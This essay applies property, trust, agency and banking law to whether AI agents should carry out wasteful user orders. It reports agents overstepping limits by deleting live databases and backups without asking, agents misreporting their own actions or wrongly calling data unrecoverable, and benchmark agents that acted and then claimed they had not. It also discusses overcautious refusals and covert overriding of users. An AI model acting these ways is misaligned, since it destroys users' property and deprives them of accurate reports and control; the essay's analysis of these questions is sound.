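On average, the models acted correctly in 81 percent of the tasks that called for action but held back in only 59 percent of those that called for restraint. They were no better at holding back when the task would change something than when it only required a report. Asking the user a question would have prevented several of the failures. For example, seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that his instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6 percent of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then claimed that it had not.

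Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a question as equally good, which makes their results less useful here because the two have very different consequences for the user. They also ran each task only once per model, on models available by May 2026. Pochampally tested several newer models and found that they also asked too little, so the problem was probably not confined to older models.

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed software developers working with an agent. When the developer had not requested any terminal commands, the agent still ran them in 10 percent of cases. Such commands can change files permanently. The developers stopped the agent early in 61 percent of the responses that included terminal commands, compared with 21 percent of the others, which suggests that they often didn't want the commands.

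Most of these tests concern agents that misread an instruction or go beyond it, so they provide little evidence about how an agent handles a clear but wasteful order. Pochampally comes closest, with scenarios in which the proposed action permanently deletes a file called thesis_final.docx. An agent that fails to ask when an order is unclear seems unlikely to ask reliably when the order is clear, but this is only a guess.

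### Two deleted databases

The best-known case of an AI agent destroying a user's data without asking is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr.AI, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which sells coding tools. On the ninth day, Tom's Hardware reported, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. He asked the agent whether it had done this without permission, and it said that it had.

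An AI agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. NDTV quoted his statement calling it "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The agent had also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025) he then recovered it himself. The agent could as easily have been wrong about this before the deletion. An agent should therefore check whether a working backup exists before it tells a user whether an action is reversible.

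Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses for development from those customers rely on. It also improved its tools for restoring data and added a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes limit the damage even when the agent fails to ask.

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, did similar harm to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jeremy Crane, says in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* that the agent deleted the company's database and backups with a single command to Railway, the firm that stored them. The outage lasted about 30 hours. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

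Neither Lemkin nor Crane had ordered any waste. Their cases show what can happen when nothing prompts the user for an answer, rather than when an agent obeys a foolish instruction. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the AI model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that Railway let one command erase the data and the backups without confirmation, and stored them in the same place. A prompt from Railway could have given Crane the chance to stop the deletion even though the agent never asked him, provided the agent could not answer the prompt itself.

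## Who bears the cost of the waste

Waste is self-regarding when the person who orders it bears the whole loss, as when a user burns his own money. It is other-regarding when somebody else bears at least part of the loss, as when he burns his employer's money. A user who confirms an order for self-regarding waste accepts a loss that is his to accept, but he can't accept a loss on behalf of people who weren't asked.

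### The losses in *Eyerman*

Louise Johnston would have borne none of the loss that the judges measured. Her heirs would have lost the $39,350, and the owners of adjoining property would have lost the $10,000. The majority also counted a loss to St. Louis, which had lost more than 14 percent of its housing units during the 1960s.

If Johnston had hired the wreckers herself in 1972, about four-fifths of the measured loss would have fallen on her instead of her heirs. Her heirs would still have inherited less, but while she was alive they could only hope to inherit, because she could have spent the money or left it to someone else.

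The executor argued that the neighbours had no right to sue on the beneficiaries' behalf. The Missouri Court of Appeals answered that they were protecting their own interests and the community's, and that any gain to the estate was "only incidental". The neighbours won, although they would have borne about a fifth of the measured loss and the heirs would have borne the rest.

### Alive, but no longer the owner

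Cases about wills can't show whether courts object to waste because the owner is dead or because someone else will bear the loss. An owner's property passes to someone else when she dies, so the two always occur together.

As Langbein points out, the limit on wasteful instructions also applies to a living settlor if the trust is irrevocable. Suppose a father puts a Rembrandt into an irrevocable trust for his daughter and tells the trustee a year later to burn it. The trustee can phone him to ask why, but must still refuse, because the daughter would bear the loss.

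| Who gives the order | Who bears the loss of the property | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A living owner | The owner | He may destroy it |
| A living settlor who has made an irrevocable trust | The beneficiaries | The trustee must refuse |
| A dead owner, by will | The heirs | Courts usually refuse |
| A dead owner who turned down a buyer while alive | The owner, at least in part | Strahilevitz would let the executor obey |

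The father and a man who burns his own painting are both alive, but they differ in ownership, and only the father is stopped. The father's order fails just as Johnston's does, even though he is alive and Johnston is dead. Ownership therefore seems to matter at least as much as death, although courts may have further reasons for distrusting the dead.

According to CALI's *Modification and Termination of Trusts*, a chapter of an online law textbook, a living settlor and all the beneficiaries can together end an irrevocable trust. The daughter's ownership was the obstacle to burning the painting, but if she is an adult and agrees, she and her father can end this trust, and whoever then owns the painting may burn it.

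Under the New Hampshire Trust Code's *Rules of Construction*, the settlor's intent "as expressed in the terms of the trust" is paramount in deciding what benefits the beneficiaries. A settlor who wrote the burning into the trust document would therefore have a better argument there than elsewhere, though he would still have to show that it was not contrary to public policy. The father gave his order a year later, so it isn't a term of the trust and the statute doesn't help him.

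### Paying for destruction in advance

The last row of the table comes from Strahilevitz's proposal to give owners a safe harbour, a set of steps that guarantees legal protection to anyone who follows them. A court would honour the order if the owner, while alive, had let others bid for the property and turned them down.

Suppose a buyer would have paid Johnston $30,000 for the remainder in her house. Under the proposal, she advertises the remainder through an auction service. The advertisement describes both the house and Johnston, because buyers need her age and state of health to guess how long they will wait. She sets a minimum price, which she may keep secret. If a bid exceeds it, the bidder gets the house at her death and she has the money to spend now. If no bid does, the executor may demolish the house.

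Suppose her minimum is $35,000 and the best ordinary bid is $30,000. If she refuses it, she gives up $30,000 that she could have enjoyed, so she bears the cost of the demolition herself. But her neighbours now know about her plan while they can still talk to her, and they can also bid. If they add $8,000 to that bid to avoid losing $10,000, the $38,000 offer exceeds her minimum and the house survives. The city could also buy the remainder compulsorily and compensate her while she could still use the money.

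Strahilevitz concedes that an auction can produce the wrong result when many people each care a little, because they may never organize a joint bid. He thinks this may explain the destruction of the Buddhas of Bamiyan, the giant statues in Afghanistan that the Taliban blew up in 2001. Large numbers of people can also want something destroyed. In 2003 a Chicago Cubs fan deflected a ball during a playoff game, and a restaurant chain later paid $113,824 for the supposedly cursed ball and destroyed it.

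Lawmakers would also have to stop owners from cheating, for example by advertising the house on a vague flyer posted in an obscure place for an hour. Still, owners are restrained by having to face the price before the property is gone, and the proposal accounts for living people who don't face it. The simple contrast between living and dead owners leaves them out.

### When the user pays without noticing

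A user who tells an AI agent to spend $1,000 on something useless knows that price but may not know what the agent itself costs to run. Providers often charge for this by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports research by the security company Forcepoint, which found that one simple request can set off tens or hundreds of further operations.

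In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes letting OpenAI's coding agent Codex buy $5 of credit whenever it ran out. While he was travelling in Europe, the agent got stuck in a loop on his computer, reviewing the same data. On some days OpenAI charged him more than twenty times. The nearly one hundred charges, each too small to make most people stop and think, came to almost $500, and he got no refund.

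Albergotti had as much self-interest as any owner, but he couldn't act on it until he saw the charges. He had never set a limit on the top-ups, and he now advises readers to set one.

Nobody ordered this waste, so it's weak evidence about users who do order waste. It does suggest how an agent can restore the restraint assumed in § 124 of the 1959 Restatement. Before starting a long job, the agent can estimate the price and offer to stop at a limit the user chooses. If the user sees the estimate and wants to go ahead, the waste affects only him and only he may object to it, so the case for applying the settlor rule is no stronger.

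Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had a similar surprise at dinner. He told Fortune (2026) that his account for Anthropic's model Claude automatically added $1,000 each time its balance ran out. Many of his employees need approval to spend past a limit, but he has no limit. His employees understandably need one more than he does, though it is odd that he has none.

### When somebody else pays

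An employee who wastes an employer's money on computing loses nothing directly, and until recently some employers encouraged such spending. Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs* reports that companies ranked their staff by how much AI they used, and Meta gave its heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Meta and Amazon have since scrapped their rankings. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget by April and now limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool.

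The evidence for larger sums is weaker. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* repeats an Axios report about a company that forgot to limit its employees' use of Claude, but nobody has named the company. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT's *Aaaand It's Gone* cites the Financial Times on an Amazon project that ran up $1.8 million over five months before anyone noticed the overspending.

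The employee, like the father, is spending someone else's money. His confirmation can't settle the matter, the employer may object, and the settlor rule applies more strongly. But the employer, unlike Johnston, can say what he wants, so the agent should find out what the employer has authorized rather than judge whether the spending is wise. A company that awards titles for heavy use has arguably authorized a lot of waste.

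Employers now express their wishes mostly through spending caps on AI use. According to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Apple was limiting its engineers to $200 a day. The advertising agency PMG sets the limit at $50. Employees who reach it more than once get either a larger budget or advice on using other models, so the cap prompts the employer to decide whether to allow more spending. Ramp, which makes expense management software, has a narrower rule. Its economist said in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* that employees may not use the most advanced models for certain recurring overnight tasks, such as compiling a daily news briefing.

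A spending cap doesn't protect a company if any employee can raise it. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting* describes a developer at the security company OX Security who used up its monthly budget for the coding tool Cursor within hours. He then found that he could raise the company's limit to more than $1 million, although he wasn't an administrator, and that the administrator wouldn't be notified. Cursor offered spending caps but left them off by default. If he had told an AI agent to raise the limit, the agent should have refused until an administrator agreed, even though the software would have allowed the change.

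A joint bank account is a harder case because the person giving the order owns some of the money. Suppose a wife tells an AI agent to spend the couple's $20,000 on something useless. The bank will probably let either spouse withdraw all of it, but that doesn't determine how much each owns. Strahilevitz defends a sole owner's right to destroy property and leaves co-owned property aside. If half the money is the husband's, he bears half the loss. He may object, and the case for applying the settlor rule to his half is stronger.

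The agent usually can't tell from the balance of a joint account whose money is whose. It could ask the husband, but that would reveal his wife's plans to him, and a woman who empties a joint account may be leaving a violent man. It seems better for the agent to ask her whether the money is hers to spend, and to decline if she says it isn't.

If a subscriber on a flat-rate plan has an agent draw the same teapot ten thousand times, his fee stays the same and the provider pays for the extra computing. Under30CEO's *AI Pricing Shock*, relying on another site's report, says that users of an agent called Grok Bot lost their weekly allowance overnight on 1 November 2026. Elon Musk replied that the agent had become too expensive to run for what it earned. It is unclear whether a fault or a change of policy caused the loss.

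The provider may object to the teapots, but it chose the price and can change the limits. Android Authority notes that Google and Anthropic have moved towards charging by use. A subscriber who stays within his allowance is using what he bought, so the provider's objection adds very little reason to apply the settlor rule.

Customers also have a reason to distrust a provider that builds the rule into its model. Refusing "wasteful" requests would save the provider money on flat-rate customers and lose it money on those who pay by the token. The judges in *Eyerman* had no financial stake in their decision. A published limit is better than a refusal that claims to be for the customer's own good, because customers can read the limit before they subscribe.

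Suppose a user tells his agent to reserve tables at forty restaurants for Saturday night, although he will eat at only one. He pays nothing, and thirty-nine restaurants hold tables that nobody will use. They would object, but they aren't part of the conversation. The agent should refuse to make the thirty-nine useless bookings, even if the user confirms that he wants them.

That answer doesn't depend on the law of wills. Even Judge Clemens, who thought Johnston was entitled to have her house demolished, wrote that an owner may not substantially impair other people's peaceable enjoyment of their property, a limit that applies to living owners as well as dead ones.

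### The user's later self

Much of the waste that seems to harm only the person who orders it may also harm his future self, who is in some ways another person. A man of 35 tells his AI agent to sell his retirement savings and spend the proceeds on something useless. The man who will be poor at 70 never agreed to this, just as the daughter never agreed to the burning of the Rembrandt. If the law protects her from her father's instructions, it may seem inconsistent not to protect the man at 70 from the instructions he gave at 35.

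Unlike the father, who gave the painting away, the man of 35 hasn't given his savings to anyone. If they already belonged to the man of 70, spending them on a holiday would be stealing. The younger man can give his later self a claim by locking the money in a pension until he retires.

The older man also has to live with the results of caution. He may regret the business he never started as much as the money he wasted. An AI agent that refuses on his behalf has to guess what he will want, and the younger man, who will become him, can usually guess better.

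This answers the case for refusing, but the agent still has good reason to tell the user more. People easily overlook a loss that is thirty-five years away. If the savings are $50,000 and would grow by 5 percent a year, the agent can point out that the user is giving up about $276,000 at 70. This brings his later interests to his attention without letting them override his decision.

### Whether all waste costs society

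One could also object that no waste is purely self-regarding, because society always loses something. The courts' favourite example, a trustee throwing $1,000 in banknotes into the sea, illustrates this poorly, because the food and furniture that the money could have bought are still there for other people to buy. The beneficiary loses the whole $1,000, while society loses little more than some paper.

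Demolishing a sound house is a real loss, and English judges considered that kind of loss in *Egerton v. Brownlow* (1853), which the Missouri majority quoted. They saw that the public loses whether an owner leaves his own land uncultivated or uses a condition to force his successor to do so. They said the law doesn't interfere with the owner's own choice, "though it may be for the public good that land should be cultivated", but doesn't let him impose it on his successor.

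An AI agent that refused every order that imposed some loss on society would have to refuse many ordinary purchases. A more workable rule would count only direct losses to particular people, such as the neighbours' $10,000 or the restaurants' empty tables.

The novelist's manuscript is a hard case for this rule because, if the book is good, thousands of readers may each lose a little. The property scholar Joseph Sax would end owners' right to destroy literary works. Strahilevitz disagrees, arguing that a writer knows his own work best and that a ban would discourage writers from putting risky ideas on paper before they had worked them out. Similarly, a novelist might never type a bad draft if he knew that his software would refuse to delete it.

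## The living owner's right to waste and the duty to carry out his instructions

Strahilevitz's defence of the novelist rests on a wider right. In English and American law, a person may ordinarily waste or destroy what he alone owns. Roman lawyers called this the *jus abutendi*, the right to misuse a thing or use it up. *Must We Have the Right to Waste?* (McCaffery, 2000) quotes the eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone, who wrote that an outright owner of land may commit "whatever waste his own indiscretion may prompt him to" without answering to anyone.

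A user who tells an AI agent to delete his only manuscript has the right to destroy it, but whether the agent has to help him depends largely on what the agent's operator has undertaken to do for him.

### The right and its limits

*Egerton v. Brownlow* (1853) is a standard authority for the owner's right to waste, although the dispute was about a peerage. The Earl of Bridgewater left his estates in trust for his great-nephew, Lord Alford, and then for Alford's male heirs. According to *Egerton v Lord Brownlow*, a summary of an earlier stage of the case, the heirs would lose the estates if Alford died without becoming Duke or Marquis of Bridgewater. He died with neither title, leaving a son. The House of Lords struck out the condition because a family that could lose its estates for lack of a title might use improper means to get one.

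The judges' remark that an owner may neglect his own farmland but can't make his successor do so was only an illustration. They left the owner alone because "so far the law respects ownership". The choice is his while the land is his, even if his neglect does harm. A user who orders the sale of his own savings is in the same position, since he isn't trying to bind anyone else.

Even a living owner can't destroy everything he owns. In 1931 a Wisconsin court rejected an arsonist's argument that he had a constitutional right to burn his own property. Landmark laws also limit what owners can destroy. Strahilevitz cites a 2001 District of Columbia case to show that the authorities can refuse to let an owner demolish a historic building, even when fire has left it an eyesore, a hazard and a financial burden. An AI agent told to hire a demolition crew for such a building should refuse until the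 owner has a permit.

*Anti-Waste*, a law review article, finds that the law identifies waste by one or more of five sometimes conflicting values: economic efficiency, human flourishing, concern for future generations, stability and ecology. The law then limits waste through targeted provisions, so on this account waste is lawful unless a particular rule forbids it. No obvious rule forbids a novelist from deleting his novel.

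Scholars disagree about whether the general right to destroy one's property deserves to survive. The 1990 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* defined an owner as someone who may even "spoil or destroy" his property, and the 1999 edition left those words out. Strahilevitz thinks the change matches a trend in American courts, which have become hostile to destruction, especially by will. He offers a qualified defence of the old right. People throw away old clothes and unsent letters every day, and reviewing such decisions would cost the state enormous sums. Destruction can also protect privacy or make a point, as when a man smashes his car outside the factory that sold it to him. Strahilevitz would accept a narrower right for works of art, modelled on the Visual Artists Rights Act, a federal statute that lets artists prevent some destruction of their work after selling it.

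McCaffery argues that the law should abolish the owner's right to waste. He thinks the right was a by-product of a sensible reform. A farmer who owns her land only until she dies has a reason to exhaust the soil. If she owns it outright and can sell it, she has a reason to look after it, because a buyer will pay more for good soil. Lawmakers therefore gave owners complete control, including a right to waste that they expected hardly anyone to use.

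That expectation was reasonable for land. But most wealth is now money, and McCaffery argues that self-interest does much less to stop people from spending money on things nobody urgently needs. He counts such spending as waste too, so he would object to both the novelist and the user who spends $1,000 on something useless.

McCaffery's alternative comes closer than anything else in this debate to applying trust law to living owners. Each owner would be a kind of trustee of his own capital. He could use the income freely and draw on the capital for urgent needs such as medical care, but he would have to leave something for whoever came next. An AI agent that enforced this scheme would have to decide whether each holiday its user booked was a need or a want. McCaffery would use a progressive tax on consumption rather than have anyone refuse the owner's orders. The tax makes waste more expensive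 but leaves the choice to the owner. Even if he is right about the harm, his argument supports raising the price of a useless purchase and gives the agent no authority to block it.

A person can also have a right to do something that he ought not to do. *A conceptual and (preliminary) normative exploration of waste (2010)* defines waste as a process that makes something useful less useful and produces less benefit than it destroys, and argues that waste is immoral. It also tentatively concludes that an owner may act wrongly if he avoidably wastes what another person needs to survive and refuses to let her use it. A baker who burns unsold bread in front of a starving man is an example, and the baker's assistant would have a good moral reason not to light the fire.

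Under the same definition, waste is hard for a helper to recognise. If deleting the manuscript relieves the novelist of a book that has made him miserable for ten years, the benefit may exceed the loss, and he is much better placed than the agent to know whether it does.

### A liberty to waste and a claim to help

In 1961 the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré, whom McCaffery quotes, described the owner's right as a "liberty to consume, waste or destroy". Lawyers often use "liberty" in a narrow sense that goes back to the American scholar Wesley Hohfeld. A person has a liberty to do something when he owes nobody a duty not to do it. He has a claim when somebody else owes him a duty.

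The novelist has a liberty to delete his manuscript, because he owes nobody a duty to keep it. He also has claims against interference, so his sister may not take his laptop to save the book. But he has no claim to her help. If she refuses to delete the file for him, he keeps his right, since he can still delete it himself. Likewise, if Louise Johnston had decided to demolish her house in 1972, no wrecking company in St. Louis would have had to accept the job.

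A user's right to waste his property does not by itself oblige an AI system to help him do it. The right is easily mistaken for a claim to help because people often say "he has a right to" when they mean only that nobody may stop him.

In some situations, though, refusing to help the owner has nearly the same effect as stopping him. If a paralysed man can operate his computer only by speaking to an AI agent, and the agent won't delete a file, he can't delete it. The same could happen to a user whose agent holds the only password to his storage, or to anyone if every provider adopted the same rule of refusal. These owners may still have no claim to the agent's help. But they can't do the task themselves or find someone else to do it, so the agent has a stronger reason to comply or at least to give them access.

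People are usually entitled to someone's help because that person has agreed to give it. A painter has no duty to paint a stranger's dining room, but once he has agreed to paint it black and taken a deposit, he can't switch to beige just because he thinks it more sensible. Trust law, agency law and banking law each deal with helpers who have agreed to act for a living owner, and none of them gives the helper a general power to veto waste.

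### Revocable trusts

A father who puts a Rembrandt into an irrevocable trust for his daughter can't have it burned a year later. He could if he had kept the power to revoke the trust, because the trustee would owe duties only to the father while the father was alive and competent. That rule is in § 603 of the Uniform Trust Code, which the Kansas Judicial Council published with the drafters' comments.

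According to the comment on § 603, the rule postpones the beneficiaries' rights until the settlor dies or loses capacity. Even then, the daughter can't challenge what he approved while he had capacity. According to a comment on § 412, an owner's freedom to be capricious ends when he puts property in trust for others. For a revocable trust, it seems in practice to end later, when he dies, loses capacity or gives up the power to revoke.

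A trustee whose settlor wants a painting burned can avoid burning it himself, but he can't keep it from the settlor. Under the Utah Code's *Settlor's powers* (2025), a trustee *may* follow the settlor's direction even when it contradicts the terms of a revocable trust, which leaves a reluctant trustee some room to refuse. The settlor can then amend the terms, in which case, according to the comment on § 602, a trustee who finds his new duties unacceptable may resign. The settlor can also revoke the trust, and the trustee must then deliver the painting as the settlor directs.

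McCouch (2018) explains that the Code treats a revocable trust as the functional equivalent of a will, and notes that § 603 has proved controversial. The controversy is understandable, because a trustee is already managing property for named people who have no remedy while he follows orders from the settlor that will leave them with nothing. But people named in a living man's will also have no remedy if he spends everything before he dies.

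The drafters also favoured the living settlor by making trusts revocable by default. In most states, a trust used to be irrevocable unless there was evidence that the settlor intended otherwise. Section 602 reverses this, so a man who signs a home-made trust document that doesn't mention revocation keeps control of his property. The drafters assumed that he probably meant the document to work like a will.

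When two people fund a revocable trust together, each can generally revoke it only for the property they contributed, and the trustee must tell the other settlor when one does so. Community property, which some states treat as belonging to both spouses, is an exception. Either spouse may revoke the trust for that property, but they can amend it only together.

Section 603 is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the rule against capricious directions as a model for AI agents. The painting, the trustee and the folly can be the same on Monday and on Tuesday. If the settlor gives up his power to revoke on Monday night, the trustee may burn the painting on Monday and must refuse on Tuesday. A user who owns his savings outright and can cancel his order at any time resembles the settlor on Monday. Trust law itself therefore doesn't apply its rule to the kind of person who most resembles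 an ordinary user. (The condition about capacity is a matter for users whose orders may not be their own choice. According to the law firm McDermott's *Trustees of Revocable Trusts*, the drafters' 2000 text had no brackets around it, though § 603 now carries them.)

### Legal agents

The law of agency has no counterpart to the rule about throwing money into the sea. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) states the main duty of obedience in § 8.09, which requires a legal agent to comply with "all lawful instructions received from the principal" about what the agent does on the principal's behalf. Lawfulness is the only qualification, so the duty extends to instructions that are foolish, expensive or eccentric.

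The duty in § 8.01 to act loyally "for the principal's benefit" doesn't let a legal agent refuse an instruction because he thinks it is bad for the principal. A broker told to sell a client's savings at the bottom of the market can't refuse on the ground that the sale doesn't benefit the client. That reading would resemble the benefit-the-beneficiaries rule in trust law, but the more detailed duties that follow § 8.01 don't support it. They forbid the agent to take benefits from third parties, deal with the principal as an adversary, compete with him, or exploit his property and secrets. These duties protect the principal from an agent who serves someone else, not from his own decisions. Section 8.09 would also mean very little if an agent could escape it whenever he disagreed.

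Good motives don't give an agent authority to disobey either. Under § 2.01, he has actual authority only if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants him to act as he does. Suppose a client tells his broker on Monday to sell shares worth $50,000, but the broker thinks this is a mistake and keeps them without telling the client. If the shares fall to $42,000 by Friday, the client has lost $8,000 that he believed was safely in cash. Even if they rise to $58,000, the broker had no authority to keep them, because he knew the client wanted them sold.

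The broker could have resigned. Under § 3.10, an agent's authority ends when he renounces it, regardless of any agreement with the principal. He may have to pay damages if he had promised to stay, but nobody can make him go on acting. The renunciation takes effect only when the principal has notice of it, so he can't resign by staying silent. If the broker tells the client on Monday morning that he won't make the sale, the client can call another broker before lunch.

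Under the Restatement, a legal agent who dislikes an instruction must comply, persuade the principal to change it, or resign. An AI agent has no job to resign from, and it would be absurd for it to stop managing a user's calendar because it objects to his selling some shares. The closest equivalent to resigning is to decline that one task openly. If the user keeps using it for everything else, he has in effect accepted a helper with a narrower role.

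### Banks and the wisdom of a payment

The most severe test of the duty to obey is an English case in which a bank followed its customer's instructions and she lost her money. According to the UK Supreme Court's official summary, *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), criminals deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband in 2018 into sending £700,000 to bank accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The couple believed they were moving the money to "safe accounts". They went to a Barclays branch in person and gave instructions for two payments from her current account. On the first visit, her husband falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the receiving company before. The bank telephoned Mrs Philipp before each transfer, and both times she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead.

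In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, a customer argued that her bank had a duty not to carry out her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe that somebody was defrauding her. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2022 that a bank could owe such a duty, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. When a customer's account is in credit and her instruction is clear, the bank must pay promptly, without weighing "the wisdom or risks of its customer's payment decisions". Lord Leggatt wrote that the Court of Appeal's view was inconsistent with "first principles of banking law".

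The court reasoned that a bank making a payment acts as the customer's agent, so the question is whether the customer authorised it. The same reasoning explains an older line of cases, named after *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, in which a bank must make inquiries before it pays. In those cases, someone with power to sign for the customer, such as a company director, uses it to rob the customer. His authority to sign cheques doesn't include authority to commit fraud, so the customer hasn't authorised the payment. Mrs Philipp gave her instructions herself and confirmed them twice. Barrister Magazine's *Quincecare duty does not require banks to second-guess customers’ clear instructions* adds doubts about a customer's capacity as another reason for a bank to inquire. In both situations the doubt is about whose decision the payment is, and a bank that has no such doubt may not substitute its own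 judgement for the customer's.

If a bank has no duty to refuse a payment that ruins a deceived customer, it is hard to argue that an AI agent must refuse a $1,000 purchase by a user who understands exactly what he is buying. The case gives weaker support to a duty to obey. The court did state that refusing would have been a breach of duty, but only as a step in deciding a claim that Mrs Philipp brought because Barclays had paid.

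The rule is also a default that a contract can change. The court said a bank could agree with its customers not to carry out a payment when it believes someone has tricked the customer, although Barclays' standard terms contained no such promise. Egalegal's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC [2023] UKSC 25*, a short case note, suggests the bank might have had a right to disobey, though no duty. This fits the official summary only if Barclays' contract gave it that right. A brokerage could likewise state in its terms that its AI agent won't sell a customer's whole account on a single order. The customer would then know about the limit before relying on the agent, which he wouldn't if the agent invented it on the day of the sale.

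Mrs Philipp kept one claim, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money after it learned of the fraud. The Supreme Court left open whether the bank owed her a duty to try promptly and whether a faster attempt would have recovered anything. An AI agent may similarly have more to do after it obeys a wasteful order. If the user regrets a useless purchase an hour later, the agent should ask the seller for a refund at once.

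The court thought regulators and Parliament should decide who bears the losses from this kind of fraud. Two weeks before the judgment, Parliament had passed an act that provides for compulsory reimbursement, though not for international payments like hers. Such schemes help people whom criminals have deceived, without requiring banks to judge whether a customer who hasn't been deceived is spending his money well.

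### Warning, declining and overriding

A good broker does more than execute orders. If a client is about to sell everything at a terrible time, the broker says so, and some brokers would refuse to place the order. On this view, the duty of obedience leaves out the care and loyalty that people value most in a professional, and an AI agent that only obeys falls well short of a good one.

The point about warnings is right, and the law accepts much of it. Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires a legal agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that he would want to have or that are material to the agent's duties. A broker who knows that a sale will trigger a $9,000 tax bill should mention it. But this duty to inform doesn't become a duty to refuse if the principal hears the facts and isn't persuaded. The principal can even decline to hear them. Under § 8.06, an agent who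 seeks consent to what would otherwise be disloyal needn't disclose facts if the principal has shown that he already knows them or "does not wish to know them". If that is enough to excuse disloyalty, it should be enough for an order that involves none. An AI therefore shouldn't have to give a further warning to a user who writes "I know what it will cost me, sell".

A bank's duty is narrower than an agent's under agency law. Barclays telephoned Mrs Philipp, but the Supreme Court held that a bank need not make inquiries when the customer herself gives a clear instruction. The agency law standard seems better for an AI agent, which often has the relevant facts in front of it and can mention the tax bill with very little effort.

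The point about declining is also partly right. Agency under § 1.01 requires the agent's consent, so nobody becomes a legal agent merely by being asked. Section 701 of the Uniform Trust Code lets a person named as trustee reject the role, and treats him as having rejected it if he does nothing for a reasonable time. A surgeon may refuse to remove a healthy finger, and a builder may refuse to knock down a beautiful house. Each is deciding only what he himself will do, which gives him no authority over the other person.

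An AI agent has no personal stake of this kind to protect and no licence to lose, so the analogy with the surgeon is looser than it looks. But its provider may have reasons not to offer a service, and is usually free to act on them and leave the job to others.

Neither point justifies overriding the user, either by preventing him from doing what he has decided to do or by secretly doing something else. In the novelist's case, the agent would only be declining if it replied, "I won't delete this, but the file is in your Drafts folder and you can delete it there." It would be overriding him if it reported that the manuscript was gone but kept a hidden copy in case he changed his mind. He may have wanted the book deleted so that nobody could ever read it. Moving the file to a trash folder that keeps it for thirty days doesn't override him if he knows about the folder, because he can empty it.

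For a clear and lawful order from a living owner who has capacity, the three bodies of law allow the following:

| Helper | Warn the owner | Decline | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee of a revocable trust | Yes | Yes, by resigning, but he can't keep the property from a settlor who revokes | No |
| Legal agent | Yes, and he should disclose material facts | Yes, by refusing the role or renouncing it with notice | No |
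| English bank with a current-account customer | Yes, though a clear order requires no inquiry | Only if the contract allows it | No |

The middle column varies because the helpers have promised different things. A customer keeps money in a current account so that the bank will pay it out on request, whereas a legal agent has agreed to a relationship that either side can end. AI agents vary in the same way. If a brokerage advertises an agent that will place any lawful trade its customers order, the agent's position is close to the bank's, and it should carry out an order to "sell everything" once the customer confirms it. A general assistant whose operator has made no such promise is freer to decline, provided it tells the user in time to sell the shares some other way.

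## Instructions that may not express what the user chooses

A broker who receives a clear order from a competent client may warn him or decline the job, but may not override him. This rule depends on the order being the client's own choice. He may instead have misread the figures, be following a fraudster's instructions, or be too confused to understand what he is doing. An AI agent that suspects any of this has equally good reason to pause whether or not the order is wasteful.

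### The unsafe bridge

Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, describes a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge. Mill argues that if there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. He does not think this really infringes the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is merely risky, Mill would let people warn the man but not hold him back, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. Mill exempts from this limit children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

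The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses a version in which the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is dangerous, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought a choice less than fully voluntary if the person makes it under duress, while mistaken about a relevant fact, in an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, through faulty reasoning, or without much thought. Few purchases would pass all those tests, so Feinberg asked only that a choice be voluntary enough, and he set the standard higher when the possible harm is larger or harder to reverse. By that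 standard, someone who buys a silly hat on impulse chooses voluntarily enough, but someone who impulsively deletes the only copy of a novel may not.

Feinberg also held that the state may interfere with a person's conduct when "temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is voluntary or not" (quoted in Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism*, 1980). A helper who pauses for this reason doesn't need to know that anything is wrong, but he must stop interfering once he has his answer.

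Suppose a user tells an AI agent to make two payments of $20,000. One is to a sculptor for a life-size bronze of the user, which everyone who knows him thinks is ridiculous. The other is the deposit on a sensible flat, to an account whose number a stranger emailed him an hour ago. The agent should pause over the deposit, even though the bronze is more wasteful, because the account may not belong to the person he means to pay.

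Waste can still be evidence of a mistake. When a careful saver suddenly orders something absurd, he is more likely than usual to have made one, so the agent should check. If it finds no mistake, the absurdity is no further reason to hold back.

Arneson thinks Feinberg was wrong to rule out hard paternalism. He argues that rights protect interests to different degrees, and that a man's right against theft covers his spare shirt button as well as his house. He calls it "fanaticism" to insist on a right when a tiny interference with it would prevent an enormous harm. This objection is serious when somebody may die, but it does little to justify blocking a useless $1,000 purchase, because the harm is modest and blocking the purchase would deny the user everything they asked for.

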